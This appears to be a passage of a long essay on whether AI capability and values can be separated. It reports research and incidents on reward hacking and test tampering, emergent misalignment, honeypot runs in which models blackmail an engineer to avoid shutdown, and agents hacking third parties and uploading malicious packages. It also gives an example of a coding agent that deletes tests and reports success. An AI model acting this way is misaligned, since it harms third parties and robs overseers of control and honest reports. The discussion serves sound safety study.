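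At first sight, these rates are reassuring because the more capable models cheated less. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose best models are among the strongest available. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), models with downloadable weights from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, and such models tend to be somewhat behind the leaders.

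The companies with the strongest models may also do the most to train cheating out of them, so results from twenty models by a handful of developers aren't enough to tell whether capability or training explains the differences in cheating. A better test would compare equally capable models with different safety training, or use the same training recipe on models of several sizes. Cheating rates can vary considerably even within one company. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

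Like the Legg-Hutter score, a cheating rate reflects both willingness and ability. An agent that is willing to tamper with a test but can't work out how will look honest. High ability can also hide a willingness to cheat. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 leading models on tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a check or altering the code that scores the work. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still solve the task honestly. If that is right, an agent with a rate of 0.8% may have good values, or it may just find the tasks easy.

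The same study found that simple changes that made the tasks harder to exploit cut cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. The models' values presumably did not change, so cheating rates are a poor measure of how values vary with intelligence, though they are useful for deciding which agent to deploy.

### When training a skill changes values

Researchers can learn more by teaching one model something narrow and seeing what else changes than by comparing different companies' models, which differ in too many uncontrolled ways. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them.

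Researchers trained GPT-4o further to write insecure code, and its answers on unrelated subjects changed as well. On eight questions they had selected, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because nothing in the new training data mentioned enslaving anyone.

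*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in a control condition where the training examples contained secure code, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. The effect also didn't appear in a control condition where the same kind of insecure code had an educational purpose, such as when a user asked for examples for a computer security class.

This second control matters most for separability. Both models learned to write insecure code, but only the one that learned to do so without telling the user became hostile. The two had much the same skill but very different apparent values, and the difference came from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. That is decent evidence that skill and values can be separated, at least at this level of capability. In practice, though, developers who tried to change one habit also changed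 much of the model's other behavior.

Later researchers looked for a cause in the models' internal activity. In 2025 Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared this activity before and after training on harmful data, and found a pattern that was strongly active on text about morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made a model's answers worse, and weakening it improved them. Further training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found that a single direction in one model's activations could be used to reduce bad answers in other models trained on different harmful data, such as bad medical advice.

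Plausibly, the model already had a concept of a malicious person from human writing, and adopting that character fit the new examples more easily than learning an isolated habit of leaving security holes in code. This would support Heylighen's claim that language models absorb values along with knowledge, though the values would include those of villains. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead emphasizes that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training. The two accounts could both be partly true, but erosion alone doesn't explain why the educational examples did so little harm.

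The original experiment's main weakness is that it measured the model's written answers to a few chosen questions, and a model that writes that AI should rule the world may not try to bring that about. Experiments on cheating come closer to measuring actions. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study in August 2026 again found that models which learned to cheat went on to more serious misconduct.

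### Teaching values on their own

If bad conduct can spread from one area to others, perhaps good conduct can too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They used fictional scenarios called honeypots, in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail.

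Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over three honeypots, which are scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The team first gave it about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios, but this helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. The most efficient examples showed an assistant giving thoughtful advice to a user who faced an ethical dilemma, rather than facing a temptation itself.

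| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in honeypots |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples of declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice examples contained one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger set of temptations. In the final rewrite, a Claude model revised each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Skipping this step removed most of the benefit, so the quality of the reasoning mattered rather than the subject.

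Claude, unlike the professor of ethics, behaved better after it learned to give better advice. Being good at judging other people's choices is conceptually distinct from being motivated to choose well, but one kind of training improved both in this model. The experiment doesn't show that the two must go together, because the model learned from examples that Anthropic had designed to express a particular character.

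Kutasov and colleagues also tried teaching models the constitution through documents and fictional stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and none was specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The team had worried that a model might memorise the constitution without following it. Models that recalled it better tended to behave better, but the models still gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe.

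These results suggest that developers can improve a model's values without teaching it a new skill, and with far less data than it was originally trained on. General ability presumably changed little, though the honeypots don't measure it. The experiments mostly used small and medium-sized models from one company, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

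Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 directly on scenarios like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had more varied training. The low blackmail rate therefore did not show that the model would behave well in other situations.

It is puzzling that this direct training generalised so poorly, because in emergent misalignment a narrow lesson spread widely without anyone intending it. The insecure code may have changed which character the model was playing, while many examples of good behaviour only teach it what to do in one kind of situation. The advice and the stories may have worked better because they described a whole character. Kutasov and colleagues lean towards an explanation of this kind but say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

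### Seeing the problem and acting anyway

A model can identify what is wrong with a plan and still carry it out. Kutasov and colleagues quote typical reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. The model wrote that using an affair as leverage could count as blackmail, called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because being shut down would end its work towards its goal. A strict motivational internalist would say that the model had not sincerely judged the act to be wrong, and its description of the act as a grey area gives that view some support. After training on the advice examples, the model rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles and accepted the shutdown.

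The engineer in that scenario was fictional, but in a July 2026 incident some AI agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI was testing how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had given them access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters to see what they were capable of. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) counted 19 attempts to hack third parties, including one to slip malicious code into a public software project.

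The agent may have attacked because it thought it was still in a game. Axios reported in August that AISI was not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test. If it thought the target was imaginary, it could have had excellent values and still attacked, just as a kind person can shoot enemies in a video game.

An agent can also be too ready to believe that it is in a game. When Anthropic investigated other incidents involving its models, it found two recurring problems: recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which Claude tended to dismiss or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software.

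Biased reasoning makes it harder to separate a failure of intelligence from a failure of values. An agent that wants to finish its task has a motive to conclude that nobody will get hurt, much as a salesman may persuade himself that a product is safe. If that conclusion is wrong, the agent is mistaken about a fact, but its goal led it to the mistake.

These incidents are relevant to whether intelligence can be separated in practice from judging goals, because they show that very capable models can still pursue a task with too little care for the people it affects. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI had set its agents to hack and had turned off safeguards that are normally on.

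Models are also unreliable judges of their own conduct. AISI's study of cheating found that models, when asked, described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often described a banned action as allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Thaman found that in 72% of cheating episodes the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving. In other cases, misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even as they mention it in their reasoning.

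### What people assume about intelligent machines

These results might surprise most people, who seem to think that a machine's intelligence is related to its morals. Myers and Everett tested whether people infer one from the other in nine experiments with a total of 3,895 participants, mostly British. In a typical experiment, participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom and rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous that AI or man would be.

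People rated the more intelligent agent as more moral. This could be reasonable if "moral" meant knowing what people consider right and wrong, since a more intelligent system would probably know more about that. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence, such as understanding norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid hurting them. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those were, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

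Participants still expected a more intelligent agent to have better motives. In one experiment, 362 people rated an agent, either a human or an AI, before and after a breakthrough that greatly increased its intelligence. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for the human. The breakthrough also made people trust the AI much more, but not the human. In the last experiment, Myers and Everett asked directly what the increase in intelligence would change. People again expected moral motivation to improve, this time by about as much for the human as for the AI.

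In that last experiment, participants expected a more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Results on danger varied across the other experiments, perhaps because a capable machine can do more damage even if people assume it means well.

Participants rated imaginary agents, so their ratings may not predict how much people would rely on a real system. In some experiments, the agents also started with very low intelligence. Participants may have doubted that such unintelligent machines could have motives at all. If so, part of the increase would reflect a belief that more intelligent machines can have motives, rather than a belief that their motives are good.

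The experiments measure people's beliefs, so they can't show whether intelligence and goals are separable in any sense, but they show that many people would find the orthogonality thesis surprising. Someone who expects smarter AI systems to behave better may often be right about current ones, because the most capable systems have usually had a lot of safety training. Myers and Everett worry that the same belief could lead the public and policymakers to demand less of that training, on the assumption that smarter systems will behave well without it.

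## Goals that leave out affected people and wider systems

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved when his food did too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes his wish as an incomplete statement of what he wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem in his talk *AI* (2024). *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026) uses the same name for a badly thought-out prompt that leads an advanced AI system to cause a disaster.

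Midas himself suffered from what he left out of his wish, but when a company or a government leaves something out of a goal, it often harms other people instead, and those who set the goal may never notice.

### When skill makes an incomplete goal worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who gives a robot a goal. The person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are too limited for all of them to keep rising. The person can't list everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy goal, a measurable target that stands in for what they want but includes only some of the attributes. The robot then raises that measure as far as the resources allow.

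Suppose a town has 10 units of resources to divide between convenience, c, and the health of its river, r. The true value of the result is ln(c) + ln(r), where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The town's planning agent aims to raise c.

| Convenience, c | River health, r | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
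| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

If the town starts at 2 and 8, the agent does some good at first. A weak agent that could move only three units would stop at 5 and 5, the best possible result. A more skilful agent keeps going past that point. Raising convenience from 9.9 to 9.99 is a gain of less than 1%, but it lowers the true value by more than twice as much as the whole move from 5 to 9 did.

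Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, an agent that fully optimises an incomplete goal will push the world's true value to people below any given level, whichever attributes the goal mentions and whatever method the agent uses. The first condition is that, for any level of value, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The second condition is that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall low enough.

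The town can avoid this result if either condition fails. If the true value were c + r, a unit of convenience would always make up for a lost unit of river health, and every split would be worth 10. But most things people value seem to have diminishing returns, which are enough to make the set compact, given some technical assumptions. The town could also pass a law that reserves 3 units for the river. The agent would then stop at c = 7 and r = 3, which is worth 3.04, still better than where it started. Without the law, r can approach zero, where its logarithm falls without limit.

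In a more realistic example, the designers of a website that recommends content value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell calculated that total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. They tried every pair of the four attributes as the goal, and each pair eventually left the site worse off than at the start.

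The theorem is about an agent that pushes its goal to the limit while the attributes compete for resources. A proxy can also work well. For example, if people found a clean river convenient, the agent might protect it. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) studies the general problem by treating the true goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy. When the proxy is very high, the true goal may reach its maximum or its minimum, depending on how the discrepancy behaves.

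*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises a proxy for the true goal. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about that goal. But even a modest amount of information can let the agent improve on the present if designers limit its capability enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest forbidding the agent to change anything its goal doesn't mention. If the town had 3 idle units, with convenience (c) at 2 and the river (r) at 5, the agent could raise c to 5 without touching the river. But designers would have to protect a large and partly unknown set of things, which is close to their original problem.

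Another remedy is to keep updating the goal to whatever matters most at the moment. At 9 and 1, a little more river health is worth nine times as much as the same amount of convenience, so the town should tell the agent to work on the river. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves the outcome as long as the agent wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. Someone still has to keep judging what matters most, and the agent must let them change its goal.

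### Agents that are unsure what people want

An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist such changes, as the earlier discussion of goal guarding explained. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, blames the way AI researchers define intelligence. They took a reasonable definition for humans, which is acting so as to achieve one's own objectives, and applied it to machines. He thinks machines should instead pursue our objectives, which they can know only imperfectly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, set out the design as three principles:

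- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences.
- It is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why a machine that is unsure whether an act is good might let people switch it off. Suppose a robot is considering an act it thinks is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. It can act without permission, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for an answer from someone who knows which value is correct.

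| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Stop | 0 |
| Ask | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Asking is best because the person will allow the act only if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a perfectly rational person is never worse than acting or stopping, and is better whenever the robot thinks the act could be good or bad. Even a robot that was 99% sure of the good outcome would ask, since asking would be worth 9.9 and acting 9.7. A robot that was completely sure would gain nothing by asking. Benavoli and colleagues confirm that a robot learning someone's tastes from their choices between risotto recipes has a reason to leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

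Russell's machine still has a final goal, to satisfy human preferences, and it doesn't judge whether those preferences are good. People evaluate the goals, and the machine learns what they have decided. This division of labour is sensible if the machine consults the right people and they answer well.

But if the person in the example gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e, or 6 − 14e. With an error rate of 10%, asking is worth 4.6 and the robot should still ask. Above about 43%, the robot does better to stop.

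The robot that is 99% sure tolerates much less human error. Asking is worth 9.9 − 10.1e to it, so it will act without permission if it thinks the person errs more than about 2% of the time. This can be the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But a robot that was wrongly confident would treat competent adults the same way, so the safety of the design depends heavily on the robot being as uncertain as it should be.

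People's mistakes also make their preferences harder to learn. Russell points out that a machine watching a chess player make a losing move might conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this, it needs a good account of how people think and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observers can't infer preferences without assumptions of this kind.

Asking only some of the people affected can lead a robot to the wrong decision, even if they answer honestly and without error. Suppose the robot must decide whether to run a factory. In the good case, which has probability 0.6, the owner gains 10 and nobody loses. In the bad case, which has probability 0.4, the owner gains 5 and people downstream lose 25, for a total of −20. The owner gains either way and so always says yes. Asking the owner is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, the same as running the factory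 without asking. If the robot counts only the owner's interests, it will leave out the downstream loss and value running the factory at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8.

Russell intends machines to serve more people than their owners. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he proposes that they learn to predict which life each person would prefer. This could require billions of separate models, and someone would have to decide how to combine them. Benavoli and colleagues note that choices between pairs of recipes show which one a person prefers but not how strongly. The strength of a preference hardly matters when choosing a recipe for one person, but it matters a great deal when weighing an owner's profit against a neighbour's drinking water. Russell lists how to compare different people's preferences as an unsolved problem, along with what to do about the preferences of evil people.

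In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that tries to maximise the sum of several people's payoffs. Voting theorems suggest that people may gain by misrepresenting what they want. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that people's work reveals their preferences if they have to earn a large enough share of the rewards themselves, because they would lose too much by misleading the robot. This makes the participants more honest, but it doesn't help people who are affected by the robot's actions and aren't part of the game.

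A machine could also satisfy people's preferences by changing them. Russell worries that it might gradually shape people to want whatever is easiest to provide, as propaganda sometimes does. If the only standard is whether preferences are satisfied, it isn't obvious why this would count as a failure. The machine would have to give some weight to what people wanted beforehand, and Russell leaves open how much.

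Even when one person and one machine want the same thing, the machine can efficiently learn only so much. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe the first provably efficient learning methods for a repeated assistance game in which the machine sees only the person's actions. Over enough rounds, these methods guarantee the pair about 63% of the reward that the best joint strategy would have achieved. Guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

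### Chang's wisdom layer

Russell's machines learn what people want without evaluating whether it is wise to want it. In *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford, makes this criticism of preference learning in general. Chang proposes a separate layer that examines a goal before the rest of the system pursues it. This layer must determine how far ahead to count consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody could undo or make up for. If it sets any of these matters aside, it must record the decision and justify it.

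In one of Chang's examples, a user tells a coding agent to clean up a project's files. The agent deletes the tests, removes some inconvenient files and reports success. The project looks tidier, but its developers can no longer tell when something breaks. A wisdom layer should have checked who relied on the tests and whether anyone could restore them.

The layer has four parts:

1. A *utility transform* rewrites the goal to take account of the time horizon, the affected parties and irreversible losses. In the town's case, it might replace ln(c) with ln(c) + ln(r).
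2. An *admissibility interface* checks the proposed action for problems such as deception or the exclusion of affected people. It can allow some harm, as when a surgeon cuts a patient who has consented.
3. A *controller* handles conflicts between the other parts. It can choose a revised goal or a reversible holding action, refer the decision to people, or refuse.
4. A *revision channel* lets people update the rules while protecting some of them from later tampering. Chang compares this to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

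Chang keeps the layer's findings as six separate measures instead of one score, so that a plan's good result on time horizon can't offset its neglect of people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a follow-up to Benavoli and colleagues' work, similarly argues for using non-Archimedean utilities, which can represent a loss so important that no amount of some lesser good makes up for it.

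How well the layer would work is unclear, because Chang leaves formulas and experiments to future research. Asking his three questions would probably have saved the river. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also applies to a rewritten goal if it still omits something, such as the groundwater. The layer's best protection may therefore be its ability to refuse or to choose a reversible action, because this limits how hard the system pursues any goal.

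The duty to keep records provides limited protection, because a company could meet it by listing the people downstream, giving them a weight of one in a million and writing down a reason. But if those people could see the record, they would at least know what to object to.

### Johnson and colleagues on wise machines

Also in 2026, a team of psychologists and computer scientists proposed building wisdom into the way a machine reasons. *Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, defines wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which techniques like optimisation can't handle. A problem may be intractable because the values at stake can't be measured on one scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because finding the best answer would take too much computing.

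On this account, a wise person has many strategies for deciding what to do, such as rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might unfold, and formal calculation. These often conflict, so the person also needs metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage their own thinking. Johnson and colleagues describe a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague who knows more about a patient's history. The cardiologist has to recognise what she doesn't know, ask for another view, and check that it fits this patient before accepting it. The researchers think current AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition.

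They also doubt that developers can make AI safe just by giving it the right values. People disagree about values, today's values may turn out to be wrong, and it is unclear whether a machine should raise average well-being, raise total well-being, or care for the whole biosphere. They would rather align AI with wise strategies. For example, a machine might lean towards inaction whenever an action risks harm according to one of several conflicting human norms. This would help the people downstream if the factory didn't exist yet, but it could protect the factory if it were already polluting the river.

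To test machines for wisdom, Johnson and colleagues would start with tasks psychologists already use. People read about a social dilemma, or a choice between options that seem impossible to compare, and reflect on what to do next. Raters score their reflections against criteria they agreed on beforehand. AI systems would get new and more detailed dilemmas, including ones an AI agent might face, such as whether to carry out an ethically debatable request. Other models could do the scoring if their scores matched those of human raters.

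The raters would have to judge the reasoning as well as the answer, because a machine can have the wrong reasons for an answer they approve of. This is difficult because the reasoning a model writes down doesn't always match how it reached its answer. Johnson and colleagues accept that no test can replace real-world experience and recommend introducing such systems slowly.

A high score also wouldn't establish the machine's motives, as with other tests of moral judgement. Johnson and colleagues report that people who reason wisely tend to care more about the common good, and they suggest that wise machines might too. One explanation they offer is that considering others often benefits the person who does it, especially if that person will deal with the same partners again or has a reputation to protect. But this gives an agent no reason to consider people who can't affect it, such as future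 generations.

Much of what they call wisdom would be useful to a paperclip maximiser, which also needs to know the limits of its knowledge and understand how people see things. They list as an open question whether someone could use wise AI for malicious purposes. Wisdom in their sense could help an agent balance the things it already cares about, but it may not make the agent care about anything new.

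### Is wisdom only more intelligence?

Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would already be wise. On this view, it would look further ahead, consider the people it affects and avoid irreversible losses, because all of these affect whether it reaches its goals. He concedes that smarter systems handle such things better on average.

Chang's main reply is that intelligence involves taking a goal as given, and that judging whether anyone should pursue it requires wisdom. This resembles Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom, though Chang doesn't claim that his layer would have a good character. He says a perfect optimiser could turn the universe into paperclips without any fault in its intelligence. Appealing to Bostrom, he then argues that the orthogonality thesis is true, and that it would be false if intelligence implied wisdom.

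This reply assumes the orthogonality thesis, so it won't persuade Müller and Cannon, who dispute the paperclip maximiser example itself. Chang also concludes that developers must build wisdom in and can't wait for it to emerge, but this doesn't follow from Bostrom's claim, which is only about what is possible.

Chang's empirical argument doesn't rely on Bostrom. He notes that language models have become dramatically more capable within three years but still flatter users, make things up and use tools unsafely. This is decent evidence that greater capability hasn't been enough to prevent these failures so far, but it can't show whether the same would be true of much more capable systems.

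A better reply doesn't need the orthogonality thesis. The objection is that an intelligent agent considers other people because they affect its goals, but some of the people it harms don't affect its goals. Suppose a factory's managers care only about total earnings. The factory earns 10 a year if it pollutes the river and 8 if it doesn't, and pollution makes the water unusable after 20 years.

| Plan | Earnings over 10 years | Earnings over 30 years |
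|---|---|---|
| Keep the river clean | 80 | 240 |
| Pollute, if the factory needs river water | 100 | 200 |
| Pollute, if the factory has its own well | 100 | 300 |

If a factory needs river water, managers who look 30 years ahead will keep the river clean. If it has its own well, looking further ahead only makes pollution more attractive to them, although the people downstream would still lose their water. Better foresight protects those people only as long as the factory depends on the same river.

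An opponent could answer that a truly intelligent manager would see that those people matter in themselves. That may be right, but it is a different objection, because it relies on the claim that intelligence brings moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it. The argument about a longer horizon doesn't support that claim.

### Who decides which parties count?

If the factory's owners installed a wisdom layer, someone would still have to tell it whose interests to count. Chang would have people draw up and revise lists of affected parties under "legitimate governance", but he knows that official approval isn't enough. In one of his examples, an employee discovers that an institution is defrauding the public, but the institution's rules forbid telling anyone. A system that only obeyed the chain of command would help hide the fraud. Chang would therefore check that an authority follows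 proper procedures, is accountable in substance, and shows no sign that wrongdoers have taken it over. He admits that these checks won't settle every case.

The harder problem is deciding to whom an authority should be accountable. A town council can follow every procedure, answer to its voters and be free of corruption, yet still send its waste to people in the next country. Those people have no vote, but calling the council's decision illegitimate for that reason assumes that they should count. Chang's test therefore can't settle who counts, because we have to decide that before we can apply it.

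Johnson and colleagues look to institutions such as governments and markets, which can channel conflicting interests in useful directions. They hope that people and machines will keep adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until these fit together. Russell would have machines learn from human behaviour of all kinds, but machines can't observe the behaviour of people who haven't been born yet. An engineer could use much the same methods to build any of these systems to serve a single family or every sentient creature.

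## Coordination among many capable agents

A group of agents might do badly even if each of them judged goals well. The designs in the previous section mostly concern one machine and the people it serves. But companies, governments and AI agents act alongside each other, and their choices can add up to a result that none of them wanted.

### Ten firms and a harmful practice

Suppose each of ten firms can adopt a practice that raises its own payoff by 5 but lowers every firm's payoff, including its own, by 1. A firm that adopts the practice alone ends at +4. If all ten adopt it, each gains 5, loses 10 and ends at −5. A firm that then stops while the other nine continue does worse, ending at −9. Whatever the others do, a firm is 4 better off if it adopts the practice.

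This is a coordination problem because when each firm does what is best for itself, the result is one they would all rather avoid. Better planning won't help, because every firm has already found its best move.

Caring about the other firms would help, but only if each firm cared a lot. When a firm adopts the practice, it gains 4 and the other nine firms lose 9 in total, so it will abstain only if it gives their losses more than 4/9 of the weight it gives its own. Ten firms that each gave the others 40% would all adopt the practice and end at −5. If one completely impartial firm abstained while the other nine adopted, they would still end at −4 and it would end at −9, so it would probably be the first to go bankrupt. It might decide to adopt the practice to survive and do good later.

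The goals don't have to be selfish. Suppose ten hospitals, each devoted to its own patients, can all use a last-resort antibiotic freely. Each hospital that does so saves five more of its own patients, but it also breeds resistant bacteria that kill one patient in every hospital, including its own. The arithmetic is the same. If all ten do it, each hospital saves five patients but loses ten, so five more die in each hospital than if none had.

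A fine of more than 4 would solve the firms' problem, and all ten would vote for it. They would have coordinated on means, though each still wanted only its own profit. They could use the same skills to fix prices, coordinating well but harming their customers. So an agreement can succeed without anyone asking whether its goal is worth pursuing.

### Is civilisation already a superintelligence?

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a founding member of The Consilience Project, which aims to improve public debate, thinks this pattern lies behind most of the dangers that civilisation faces. Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, discuss his argument in a podcast of more than three hours. It goes roughly as follows:

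1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. Most goals cover a few people, a limited time and a handful of measures, and it is easier to work out how to reach one than to make sure that reaching it won't damage something else.
2. Markets and states combine the intelligence of huge numbers of people. Markets, for instance, reward some people for finding new ways to make money and others for exploiting whatever works. Companies and states together are therefore "already a general autonomous superintelligence", which runs on human minds as well as computer chips and serves a collection of narrow goals.
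3. Competition punishes restraint. A company that paid the full environmental cost of its copper would price itself out of the market. A people who refused to whip oxen would have grown less food than neighbours who ploughed, and would have lost to them in war.
4. AI helps with almost any goal and improves almost any other tool, so it speeds all of this up.
5. Institutions with narrow goals will build AI to serve those goals. Competing companies and nations therefore can't safely build a superintelligence.

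The ten firms illustrate step 3 well, but they are a problem for step 2. They all end at −5, so as a group they are bad at reaching their own goals. A price-fixing cartel is good at reaching its goals, at its customers' expense. Schmachtenberger tends to treat these cases as the same, but they need different remedies. The ten firms need an agreement that they would all welcome, whereas the cartel's customers need someone to take their side against firms that are doing well.

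The evidence for step 4 is also mixed. Hagens, who hosts the podcast, cites the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. He says that energy efficiency has risen by 36% since 1990 while energy use has risen by 63%. These figures don't show that efficiency caused the increase. The world's population also grew by about half in that time and many people became richer, so energy use might have risen even faster without the gains in efficiency.

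Schmachtenberger's solution is wisdom, which he ties closely to restraint, and agreements that bind everyone. His example is the Sabbath. If some people worked seven days a week, they would get ahead and the rest would have to follow, so religious law made everyone stop for a day. People could then spend that day reflecting on which goals were worthwhile. This is a better example than most because the rule both ends a race and gives people time to evaluate their goals. He is also wary of a central authority strong enough to impose such rules on the whole world, since nothing would keep it in check. He wants an alternative to both catastrophe and dystopia, but he doesn't describe it in enough detail to judge whether it would work.

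In September 2026 the writer Jonathan Rowson applied a similar criticism to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the whole range of human cognitive abilities. In *AGI*, Rowson (2026) argues that safety is supposed to depend on giving AI the right goals, yet "we have chosen the wrong goal for AI" by trying to build AGI at all. He doubts that a lack of general intelligence causes many of the world's major problems, except perhaps some in medicine. He blames things like greed, delusion and perverse incentives, which he expects more intelligence to amplify.

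Rowson is right to ask whether AGI is worth building, a question that safety work can easily skip. His answer is less convincing. Schmachtenberger, who shares many of his worries, accepts that AI could help with fusion power, batteries and crops as well as cancer. It is also unclear whether "we" chose to build AGI. If each company is building it mainly because its rivals are, humanity chose it only in the sense that the ten firms chose to end at −5. One test would be whether each company would stop if it were sure the others would.

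People in Schmachtenberger's and Rowson's circles often call the world's overlapping crises, and the causes they are thought to share, the "metacrisis". Sceptics in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, complain that the idea is vague and full of jargon. They prefer to define a specific problem and solution, with some way to tell whether the solution is working. They also object that the term treats very different threats as equally important, when AI may be far more urgent than soil erosion. A single reform that solves all these problems seems less likely to exist than several that each solve one.

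Defenders answer that if the causes of these threats remain, new threats will appear as fast as anyone can deal with the old ones. That could be true, but defenders would have to show that the threats share a cause. Competition drives arms races, but Schmachtenberger himself says that communist and feudal societies also damaged their environments, and that people drove other species to extinction long before markets existed.

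### A race to build AI first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models competition between AI developers as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Its explicit assumptions make it easier to examine. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise.

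A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Enmity, e, is how much each team minds a rival's success. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

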